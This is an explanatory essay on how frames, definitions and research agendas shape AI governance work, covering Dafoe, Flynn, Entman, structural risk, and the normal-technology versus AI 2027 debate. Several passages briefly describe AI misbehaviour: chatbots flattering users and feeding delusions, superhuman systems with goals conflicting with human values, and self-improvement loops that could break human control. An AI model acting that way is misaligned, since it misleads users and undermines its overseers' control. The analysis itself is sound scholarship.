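# Frames and research maps in AI governance: how questions get chosen and what gets left out

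## AI governance as a field with more questions than researchers

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the term also refers to the study of them. The field is young and has far more open questions than researchers, so some of its literature helps people decide what to study instead of answering questions. Framing documents propose a way of seeing the problem, while research maps divide it into parts and list what should be studied in each. Because there are so few researchers, choosing some questions leaves others unstudied for now.

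### What the term covers

Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford, described the field in *AI Governance* (2018) as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems". In his account, AI safety researchers work on the technical side of building AI, while governance researchers study the institutions around the people who build and use it, and whether those people have the incentives, time, training and support to act for everyone's benefit.

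The handbook chapter *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022) defines the term in two parts. The descriptive part is the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape AI. The normative part is the hope that these lead to good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. Dafoe also stresses that governments are only one source of governance.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas defined the field more broadly in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), as the "study and shaping" of governance systems that affect "existing and future" AI, in ways that help the world choose what role advanced AI will have. This definition can include a civil servant who drafts rules for chatbots already on sale, whom Dafoe's 2018 sentence leaves at the edge of the field.

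A few other terms recur in this literature. An existential risk is a danger of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Longtermism is the view that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what people do now. A theory of change is an account of the steps that lead from an action to a later result. Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models, though Maas found three competing ways to define the category: by the computing power used in training (one proposal sets the threshold at 10^26 operations), by comparison with the best existing models, or by dangerous abilities such as designing chemical weapons.

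### Who does the work and who pays for it

Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, guessed in January of that year that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. The count excluded people who worked in the field for other reasons. A reader pointed out that some organisations on Clarke's list, such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, employed very few people motivated by long-term concerns.

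Stephen McAleese cast a wider net in September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts about 500 full-time equivalents in non-technical AI safety, which takes in policy, governance and advocacy, against his figure of 100 for 2022. Google Scholar profiles with an "AI governance" tag went from 45 to more than 300 over the same period. Some of the larger entries in his table give an idea of who these people work for:

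| Kind of employer | Full-time equivalents in McAleese's count |
|---|---|
| University centres | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (25), CSET (20) |
| Independent institutes | GovAI (40), Epoch AI (20), Ada Lovelace Institute (15), AI Now Institute (15) |
| AI companies | OpenAI (10), Google DeepMind (10) |
| Government bodies | European AI Office (50), UK AI Security Institute (25), US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (10) |
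| Campaign groups | Pause AI (20), ControlAI (10), Future of Life Institute (10) |

The fivefold rise probably overstates the real growth. McAleese made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. Organisations that opened in 2023 or later account for about 195 of the 489 posts in the table. The other 294 are at organisations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100 people in total. Either those organisations roughly tripled in size in three years or the first count missed many of their staff, and both are probably partly true.

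The 2025 figure also has problems. The non-technical table omits Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies. When McAleese posted *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader thought it significantly underestimated the field, while McAleese conceded that his Leverhulme figure might be too high. Even doubling the total would give a workforce of about a thousand. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) speculated that the people at AI companies who focus on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

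Charities and private donors paid for most of the early work. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) thanked the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute for funding. *A summary of current work in AI governance* reported that private philanthropy was still paying for most of the field in June 2023, and suggested that this gave major funders' decisions an outsized effect on which lines of work grew. Public money has come in since. The three government bodies in the table, all created in 2023 or later, account for 85 of McAleese's 489.

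### Unsettled terms and a moving subject

AI governance researchers often disagreed about terminology, which can make it harder for a small field to agree on its questions and manage a long list of them. Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty definitions of "artificial general intelligence". "AI strategy" and "AI governance" each had several competing definitions.

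Some of these disagreements change the answers to practical questions. Maas cites work by Murdick and others on how an analyst's definition of "AI research" affects which measures of progress apply, and so which country appears to be ahead. Two researchers could disagree about which country leads without noticing that they are using different definitions.

The subject also changed while people were studying it. Much early work on governing advanced AI assumed that such systems would come from new first principles, from programs that improve themselves, or from copying the brain. Then the leading companies got their results by scaling, which means training existing kinds of model with more data and computing power. Regulators have little to monitor if a small team can make the decisive breakthrough without much hardware, but they can monitor chips if progress requires enormous quantities of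 them. A list of priorities drawn up for the first case becomes outdated in the second.

When Dafoe published his research agenda in 2018, he called scholarly attention to AI "negligible" and warned that newcomers could need several months to get up to speed. In *Advanced AI Governance*, Maas (2023) still found a lack of clarity, both inside and outside the field, about what its different research programmes were.

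### Flynn's case for disentangling first

*Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017) made an early argument that somebody had to sort out the questions before most people could usefully answer them. When he wrote it in September 2017, Carrick Flynn was managing the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had been its main recruiter for over a year. The post was written for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it partly explains to talented would-be colleagues why there was so little for them to do yet.

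Flynn began with questions such as whether AI research should be open, how governments could calm an arms race, and whether the world would be safer with one leading AI power or several. Each answer depends on the others, and the field had no settled concepts or methods for tackling any of them. He called the work of separating and defining such questions "disentanglement research", which he admitted was a "squishy made-up term". Ben Garfinkel, who had commented on the draft, gave the example of asking what the plausible paths of AI development look like and how their policy implications differ. Without a decent list of scenarios, researchers can't tell whether a policy that helps in some would fail in others.

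Flynn thought very few people could do this well, and the only good indicator he knew of was having done it before. His best tip for beginners was to read around, find a topic, and "do magic". But he thought those few would have great leverage, because once a question is clear, an economist, a lawyer or a specialist on China can take it up. A good disentangler would therefore be "creating jobs" for dozens or hundreds of others.

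Flynn then made a much stronger claim, that most concrete policy work would have to wait. He argued that nobody yet knew whether a national AI lab or strict liability for AI accidents was desirable, and that early moves are hard to reverse. Lobbyists who have just won a law will struggle to win its opposite, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He made exceptions for three recommendations he considered robust: funding safety research, committing to the common good and avoiding arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint intergovernmental research projects. Everyone else, he thought, should build skills, get into positions of influence and be ready to act at short notice.

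Several readers could not tell what disentanglement research looked like. One asked for three good examples, with about a sentence on each, and said the post would attract nobody new without them. Someone replied that the work resembled very good analytic philosophy and suggested Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy.

A more damaging objection concerned the method. AI strategy depends on complex organisations such as governments, companies and academic communities. A commenter wrote that if ten smart effective altruists tried to sort the medical establishment into neat, non-overlapping hypotheses, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that anyone with years of experience in medicine could refute in minutes. If the same is true of AI, the scarce resource is knowledge of how these institutions work from the inside, and people should get it by working in them, on less important issues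 if necessary.

The objection is strongest for questions about how a particular ministry or company will behave, because some insiders know. It is weaker for Garfinkel's scenarios, for example, since nobody has years of experience with AI systems that do not exist. The two sides disagreed less about careers than about theory, as both wanted people inside institutions. Flynn wanted them there to be ready for the answers, while the commenter thought they would find some of the answers there.

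### Policy did not wait

The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed". In the original comments, someone who claimed an inside view of Washington disputed its advice to hold off on policy. The commenter argued that delay can do as much harm as a mediocre recommendation, because other people keep lobbying in the meantime and gain the influence that comes with being early. China had just published a national AI strategy and Washington think tanks were hiring. The commenter expected that AI would not stay neglected for long, and that holding back would lead to "less considered policy".

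That forecast has held up well. By the middle of 2023 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, the European Union was working on its AI Act, and the British government had announced its own approach to regulation. In October 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported the first meeting of a US government task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It also described AI safety groups as a major source of money in that autumn's congressional elections. As of Maas's two reviews in late 2023, the clarity that was supposed to come first had not arrived, and anyone still waiting for it had taken no part in drafting the first big AI laws.

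Flynn's worry about early mistakes was still reasonable. Maas gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. Definitions of frontier AI based on computing power could become outdated in the same way. But the need for constant revision is a stronger argument for having people who can revise the threshold than for staying away. Nobody knows how much harm the waiting did, because nobody recorded how many people took the advice or what they would have done otherwise.

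By 2022 Clarke was recommending a middle course, in which most policy work would build general capacity to deal with AI, such as government monitoring of its development, and the field would push specific measures only where they were obviously good. Clarke shared the fear that rules might constrain later policy, but did not want the field to reach a crisis and "only then start learning" how policy gets made.

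### From strategy to implementation

Clarke also laid out the field's work as a spectrum. At the foundational end, strategy research looks for high-level goals worth pursuing (the search for "strategic clarity"). Tactics research looks for plans to achieve those goals. Policy development turns a plan into a precise request in suitable language, advocacy gets the right person to put it to the right official at the right time, and civil servants or company staff handle implementation.

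Suppose a strategy researcher concludes that AI progress will come in sudden jumps. Only a few companies would then matter much, and getting them to cooperate becomes a goal. Cooperation may conflict with competition law, so a tactics researcher works out how to reduce the conflict. Someone else drafts the guidance, someone takes it to the regulator, and the regulator applies it. Later steps can also send researchers back to earlier ones, as when an advocate learns that a proposal is politically hopeless. In 2022 one reader doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone through all of these steps.

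Strategy research is open to more people on Clarke's account than on Flynn's, because a strategic question can be narrow. For example, how much computing power the human brain uses is a fairly narrow question, but it bears on when very powerful AI might arrive, and therefore on whether there is time to train a large body of experts slowly. Clarke thought narrow questions were often the better choice, particularly for junior researchers. A junior researcher may well lack the reasoning that connects the narrow question to the large one, but someone who understands the connection can write it down once for everybody.

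Clarke lists research agendas under field-building, alongside fellowships and introductory courses, and field-building is not on the spectrum. This makes sense for research maps, because a map can list questions for any stage, from brain computation to the wording of a statute. Framing documents belong at the strategy end because they are about what the problem is. If a framing document gets that wrong, the plan, the bill and the agency that build on it can all be well made and still address the wrong problem.

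## What a frame is and how it selects questions

A frame is a way of describing a situation that selects some aspects of it and makes them more salient in a text, meaning easier to notice, understand or remember. This definition follows *Framing*, a standard account by the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). A complete frame defines the problem, diagnoses its causes, makes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy.

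Entman's example was American foreign news during the cold war. Journalists treated certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned "atheistic aggression" and commended American support for the other side. Many texts contain only some of these four parts, and a single sentence can contain several.

Writing about AI governance has the same parts. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, analysed 49 AI policy documents and found that "governance" was itself one of the frames in them, so the field's name can imply a view of what is wrong and why. In this frame, the problem was that AI development took too little account of society's needs, one cause was that a few large companies dominated it, and the remedy was a more active role for the state and the public. The documents were vague about how to stop vested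 interests from capturing the new arrangements.

Selecting some aspects means leaving out others, and Entman thought the omissions could matter just as much. He cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Of those asked, 72 percent chose the first. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two programmes by the number of deaths, so that under the first "400 people will die", only 22 percent chose it.

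Entman's other example looks more like what could happen in a research field. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued about whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time. Almost none of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not consider it newsworthy. As a result, it gained few supporters, and leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. A research question could stay unstudied in the same way because nobody has published on it.

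But neither example involves researchers choosing topics. Entman stressed that readers don't necessarily adopt a text's frame, because their existing beliefs also matter. He thought framing worked on political issues largely because most people don't supply the causes and remedies that a text leaves out. Professors train their students to supply them, so researchers should resist framing better than survey respondents do, at least when they know the alternatives.

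### Why disputes between frames last

The policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön were more interested in how people act on frames. In *Between representation and narration*, Braun quotes their description of a frame as a perspective that lets people make sense of "an amorphous, ill-defined, problematic situation" and act on it. Flynn found AI strategy in a similar state in 2017.

Rein and Schön (1991), in *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, tried to explain why evidence rarely settles certain controversies, such as those over nuclear arms and welfare. In their view, each side's frame combines facts, values, theories and interests, so nobody can separate the factual part and resolve it first. The two sides also "disagree about the nature of their disagreements".

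UIA's *Generative metaphor and policy-making* retells Schön's example of slum housing. People who see a slum as a blight want to remove it, as a surgeon removes diseased tissue. People who see it as a natural community want to help it thrive. The first group might count unsafe buildings and the second might count residents who depend on their neighbours, and both counts could be accurate. Schön called the step from such facts to a recommendation the "normative leap", a phrase quoted in Laetus in Praesens' *Using Disagreements for Superordinate Frame Configuration*.

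Scholars have not agreed on how much frames influence politics. In *Approaches to policy framing*, Dodge and Metze (2024) sorted 68 journal articles into five approaches. The largest group, with 21 articles, used frames to explain why policies change or stay the same. But Dodge and Metze list as an open question whether frames influence policies or only appear in them. The same doubt applies to AI research, where a funder may adopt a frame to justify grants it already wanted to make.

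### Theories, definitions, metaphors and taxonomies

People often use "frame" loosely for related things, such as theories. A theory is an account of how something works, and evidence can count against it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a theory of how powerful technologies spread, which a review in the online law journal Jotwell summarises in three stages. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. If most firms reorganised their work within weeks of every new model, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The theory is not a frame by itself because it doesn't include a view of what is wrong or what anyone should do.

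A definition determines which things a word covers. Defining frontier AI as any model trained with more than 10^26 operations does not establish whether such models are dangerous.

A metaphor can produce a frame, as "blight" did for slums. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, complain that both utopian and dystopian writers treat AI as "akin to a separate species". Someone who thinks of AI as a species is more likely to ask how to contain it or live alongside it than how a hospital should buy it.

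A taxonomy sorts cases into classes, such as AI risks caused by misuse and AI risks caused by accidents. If people assume that the classes cover every case, they will stop looking for cases that fit none of them.

### Whether a frame can be false

Parts of a frame can be false. Its diagnosis is a factual claim about causes, and a frame often comes with predictions. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting events such as elections. Researchers can test this by having both forecast the same events.

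The selection can't be false in the same way, so a better test is whether it leaves out something that would change the decision. Both descriptions of the disease programmes were accurate, yet people chose differently depending on which one they read. Each description was therefore a poor guide by itself, but a reader who sees both can tell that the programmes are the same. A frame's usefulness also depends on the purpose, so one that suits an engineer may not suit a diplomat. Evidence can inform the moral judgment but can't settle it.

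Schön was more pessimistic. He held that facts cannot resolve a conflict of frames because each side has already filtered the facts, and that someone attached enough to a frame can fit any evidence into it. Because it depends on attachment, the second claim is mostly about stubborn people. Someone can protect a scientific theory in the same way, and scientists don't conclude that theories are untestable. In both cases, it helps to get people to say in advance what would change their minds.

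### What the split between misuse and accident hides

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the most common way of sorting AI risks, into misuse and accidents, had become a frame with a serious omission. Misuse meant using AI unethically, such as making a fake video to disrupt an election. An accident meant a system behaving in an unintended way, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so the natural remedies are to restrain the malicious user or make the engineer more careful.

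They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and institutions around people, and how those in turn affect the technology. Structural risk is the risk of harm arising in this way, without anyone misusing the technology or making a mistake. They used the example of European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a huge war, even though the trains ran as intended. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, so the example is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

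In a 2020 essay, Dafoe made the same point with the combustion engine, whose effects include urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare, strategic bombers and climate change. These effects are hard to trace to one careless or malicious person, or to a moment just before the harm when somebody could have stepped in. A safety inspector examining an early engine could have asked whether it might explode or whether robbers might use it to get away, but neither question would have helped the inspector foresee urban sprawl or climate change. Bombers fit this description less well, since people drop bombs on purpose, but no single pilot or general made long-range bombing possible.

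The practical test is to imagine one person or company behaving better. If the risk would stay about the same because somebody else would do the same thing under the same pressure, the structure deserves attention. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

They think AI and the structure affect each other. AI can change the structure. If it helps one country find another's missiles and submarines, the second country may fear losing its ability to retaliate and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI takes part in the fighting. The structure can also affect AI, as in a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, but investigators overturned that diagnosis when they found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake.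 Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that jerky driving would look bad next to competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

The crash was still partly an accident, which is why *structural* works poorly as a third category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a lens for looking at any risk. It therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, but a researcher can ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk. Some writers still use the word as a category. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, writes of "structural risks" from the rapid integration of AI across industries. The forum post's author later commented that the vocabulary mostly added confusion, and that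 it was enough to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture.

The labels also affect whom people blame, which is the moral part of Entman's definition. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs. misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), readers argued about whether "accident" excuses negligence. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. Shah thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. A company that disables a brake under competitive pressure might well prefer the label "structural" for that reason.

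### Three lenses on a flattering chatbot

Chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, a current problem that researchers call sycophancy. Narayanan and Kapoor mention it as a source of "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot appears to feed a user's delusions, and note that such effects surprised most observers. Each lens leads to a different research project on sycophancy.

| Lens | Research questions |
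|---|---|
| Misuse | Who deliberately sets up flattering companions to get money or personal information from lonely people? How could companies detect them? Which penalties would deter them? |
| Accident | Which part of training makes a model agree with false beliefs? Can testers find the problem in long conversations before release? Which users are most vulnerable? |
| Structural risk | Do companies lose customers when they make a chatbot less agreeable? Does charging by subscription create different incentives from selling advertising? If millions of people confide in chatbots, what happens to friendships and to demand for counselling? |

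The first row needs people who study fraud, the second needs machine-learning engineers and psychologists, and the third needs economists and sociologists. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise wanted social scientists and historians to join engineers in studying AI risk in general. Even an excellent research programme that began from misuse and accidents alone could have nobody on its staff able to study the third row.

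How much money the third row deserves depends on whether users leave a chatbot that contradicts them, which somebody could measure. If they do, a company that fixes the problem will lose users to a more flattering rival, and the industry probably needs a common rule. If users don't mind, or prefer honesty, then competent engineers can fix most of the problem one company at a time, and the structural lens adds little.

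### Dafoe's three perspectives

Dafoe's 2020 essay also set out three broader perspectives on what kind of thing advanced AI will be. From the superintelligence perspective, the main concern is an AI agent far more capable than people. This perspective is most useful if AI progresses very fast, for example because AI systems improve themselves. The ecology perspective is about a large and varied population of AI systems, some of which resemble services or companies more than agents. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, imagined a world in which machine workers displace people economically without any single moment of takeover. The third perspective treats AI as a general-purpose technology like steam power or electricity. On this view, even fairly ordinary AI could reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper or weaken nuclear deterrence.

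These perspectives imply different funding priorities, though Dafoe did not specify amounts. If superintelligence may come soon from rapid self-improvement, money should go to AI safety and to the few groups most likely to build it, to give them the best possible safety expertise and organisation. The other two perspectives see risk in many more scenarios, so they support funding more fields, including social science and policy. Dafoe thought this was especially true of the general-purpose technology view. A funder persuaded by the first perspective might pay for alignment researchers at a leading laboratory, while one persuaded by the third might pay for labour economists and experts on submarine detection. A funder who held the ecology view would presumably add research on how large numbers of AI systems interact.

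Dafoe thought the broader perspectives could imply a level of risk comparable to that of the superintelligence perspective, including risk of human extinction, by less direct routes. He suspected that people worried about extinction often preferred the superintelligence perspective because it gave the most concrete and direct account of how humans could lose all power. A concrete account makes a danger more salient without making it more likely. His analogy was cancer, where policies to reduce smoking can do more good than spending on chemotherapy. He did not regard the perspectives as mutually exclusive, and favoured a broad portfolio.

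The superintelligence perspective now includes a timeline. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks it into three claims: AI will automate most of the work of building better AI within a few years, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task, and those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim specifies how soon or how quickly the change will happen, so someone could expect superintelligence eventually and still reject all three.

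### Normal technology and *AI 2027*

Two documents from April 2025 are now the usual examples of the opposing views. *AI 2027* is a detailed story of the near future by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the story, AI systems take over coding and then AI research. Kokotajlo introduced it as a concrete scenario and said the group was "highly uncertain" about it.

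Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is the other. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The frame is unusually explicit because they present "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. Restating the argument in their newsletter in September 2025, they wrote that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to an effect on society. In their view, institutions therefore have many chances to intervene and can worry less about the speed of development.

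The two views lead to different questions. Followers of *AI 2027* ask how much AI speeds up AI research and whether companies can protect their models from theft. Narayanan and Kapoor ask what slows adoption in each industry, and which laws and working habits would have to change. The two camps even disagree about which questions make sense. When the *AI 2027* group asks what the world will look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that it will look much like 2025, and they think detailed scenarios are meaningful only within the other worldview. They made a similar complaint about a reply from Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's co-authors, because his list of the main disagreements was quite different from theirs. This kind of dispute fits Rein and Schön's account of frames.

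Both sides have revised some of what they wrote. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "normal" had misled readers and that plain "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. The more important change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. In September 2025 they wrote that their argument held even if AI improved itself, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine-learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrived, such as recursive self-improvement. By September 2026 he was arguing that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could break human control and was a better target for regulation than the computing power used in training. He still expected outside bottlenecks to prevent a sudden leap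 to superintelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) also apply the frame to software engineering, where it looked vulnerable. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* divides knowledge work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI compresses execution, while the other two parts resist automation however capable the models become. The survival of software jobs is evidence that mass layoffs don't automatically follow once AI can write the code. It is much weaker evidence that AI won't replace software engineers in the future, because that depends on whether later models can decide what to do and deliver the result.

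Three of the *AI 2027* scenario's authors moved their forecasts later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It acknowledged some misses, including that China had not centralised its AI projects in the way the scenario described and that a survey showed no rise in the importance the public attached to AI. It also lowered its estimate of the chance of a very fast takeoff, after noticing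 that its model had ignored the time needed to train new systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position between the two views is coherent, and say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". But their own revisions make the gap look smaller. Someone can accept their account of slow adoption and still think it might fail at recursive self-improvement, which is roughly what Narayanan said in July. Both views allow for progress in AI coding, so such progress doesn't show which is right. They differ mainly on what happens outside the laboratories after AI has taken over most AI research.

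Critics have attacked the word "normal" as well as the argument. *AI is not normal technology* disputes the step from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, though it says some of the policy advice may be right for the opposite reasons. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats calling AI normal as a rhetorical choice. The journalist Derek Thompson thinks the most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is normal. But the economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, complained that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across in San Francisco was about whether self-improvement was near, and he had come to doubt that this was the right thing to discuss.

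### Definitions and measures as frames

A definition can influence research without expressing any opinion about AI. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Maas points out that apparently neutral definitions still treat one feature of the technology as the most relevant. He cites a finding by Krafft and colleagues that AI researchers tend to define AI by what it can technically do, whereas policymakers more often define it by comparison with human performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that comparing AI with humans might turn policymakers' attention towards future threats. That is plausible, since the comparison raises the question of when machines will overtake humans, but it is also possible that officials who already worry about the future choose the definition that suits their worry.

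Definitions have more force once they are in a law. Maas notes that courts in many countries read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may interpret "frontier AI" differently from the experts who proposed it. He calls it "governance misspecification" when a rule's target turns out to be a poor proxy for its purpose, as with the computer export threshold that officials had to keep raising in the 1990s.

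Measures work in a similar way, and the *AI 2027* group's forecasts depend heavily on one. The group used to rely mainly on the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. In mid-2026 it gave most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version of the model, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate until uplift reaches the level of an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

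The starting figure is uncertain. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x. A study by the evaluator METR found between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 4x gives about 13 months and starting from 1.2x gives about 33. Even a perfect measurement of uplift would be little help in estimating how quickly other industries change, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important.

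A measure becomes most influential when people want to regulate by it. The discussions Smith describes are partly about whether to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow or pause AI progress. Anyone who tried this would need a way to tell how far the frontier had moved. For example, regulators might choose perplexity as the measure and set a limit that companies could pass only with adequate safeguards.

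Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words (strictly, fragments of words). Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If those were 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 for a four-word passage, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

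Perplexity is attractive as the basis for a limit because it is a single number that a company can calculate for any language model on a fixed set of texts. But such a limit treats the danger as a property of the model, specifically how well it predicts text. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its systems became more powerful, and the limit might even encourage companies to use that kind of training.

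Narayanan would rather target the closed loop of self-improvement, which would need a different measure, perhaps of how many decisions in AI research people still make or check. Two companies whose models had the same perplexity could score very differently on that measure. Researchers who expect a perplexity limit will study which texts to test on and how to catch cheating, while those who expect a rule about closed loops will study how much of a research process people can still understand.

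## What a research map is and how one is built

Every research map has a rule for what is in scope, a way of dividing the subject into parts, and lists of open questions. Most also point readers to existing work, and some state which questions matter most. The way the subject is divided is easy to overlook because it looks like an ordinary table of contents. But people tend not to ask a question that fits under none of the headings, and a question that fits under two can end up only partly answered under each.

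Four maps of AI governance each divide the subject differently. Dafoe's 2018 agenda divides it by kind of inquiry. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) arranges technical questions in a grid. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, members of the technical governance team at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sort about 400 questions by four possible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the steps an organisation takes to manage a risk.

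### Deciding what is in scope

Dafoe limited his agenda to extreme risks and named four. Surveillance, lie detection and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian governments very hard to remove. AI could cause a war between great powers, possibly nuclear. Superhuman systems could have goals that conflict with human values. Competition could force everyone to keep giving up things they care about to stay powerful and rich.

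Dafoe explained that he focused on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme stakes, including many effective altruists. He added that this focus did not necessarily mean that extreme outcomes were likely, or that the most important risks were the extreme ones. This suited his readers, since a foundation that has already decided to spend its money on preventing catastrophes doesn't need another argument for doing so but could use a list of things to fund. However, people can easily pass on a list of questions without its preface. Someone who notices that the agenda has nothing on biased hiring software, for example, might then conclude that experts think the subject unimportant, rather than that Dafoe was writing for readers with other priorities.

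He also had to decide how large an effect must be to count. He chose the term "transformative AI", meaning AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, which is a lower bar than another industrial revolution. A broad term lets a small field learn from the many people who study AI's ordinary effects, but it could also distract the field from the largest ones. He didn't set the bar higher partly because the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

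Reuel and colleagues limited their map to "technical AI governance", their name for technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, such as a method for detecting AI-generated images. They left out work that directly makes AI systems safer or more capable, and governments' own use of AI. The boundary is blurry in places, and they admitted that their chapter on security comes close to AI safety. They also took no position on whether the policies behind their questions are good. Some of those policies conflict, since giving outside researchers broad access to a model can make the model easier to steal.

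Barnett and Scher list four risks, almost the same as Dafoe's: loss of control over AI, war, lasting authoritarian rule and misuse. They add misuse, for example by terrorists who want a biological weapon, and drop the gradual loss of values through competition. One reason for the difference may be that they wrote partly for the American national security community. Ziosi and colleagues focus on how organisations find and reduce safety risks from frontier AI, rather than starting from a list of risks.

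### How the division decides what people see

Dafoe explained his three clusters of questions by comparing the field to building a new city. Somebody has to know the price and strength of steel, which corresponds to the *technical landscape* of what AI could do, how fast it is improving and how hard it is to make safe. Developers, residents and businesses want different things and can harm one another, which corresponds to *AI politics*. Somebody also has to propose a master plan that these groups could agree on, which corresponds to *ideal governance*.

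The clusters roughly follow academic disciplines. Dafoe wanted forecasters, economists and neuroscientists for the first, specialists in politics and national security for the second, and scholars of ethics, psychology and religion for the third. This grouping makes it easy for newcomers to find colleagues, but it is less helpful for problems that require an engineer and a diplomat to work together. Dafoe expected most research to draw on more than one cluster.

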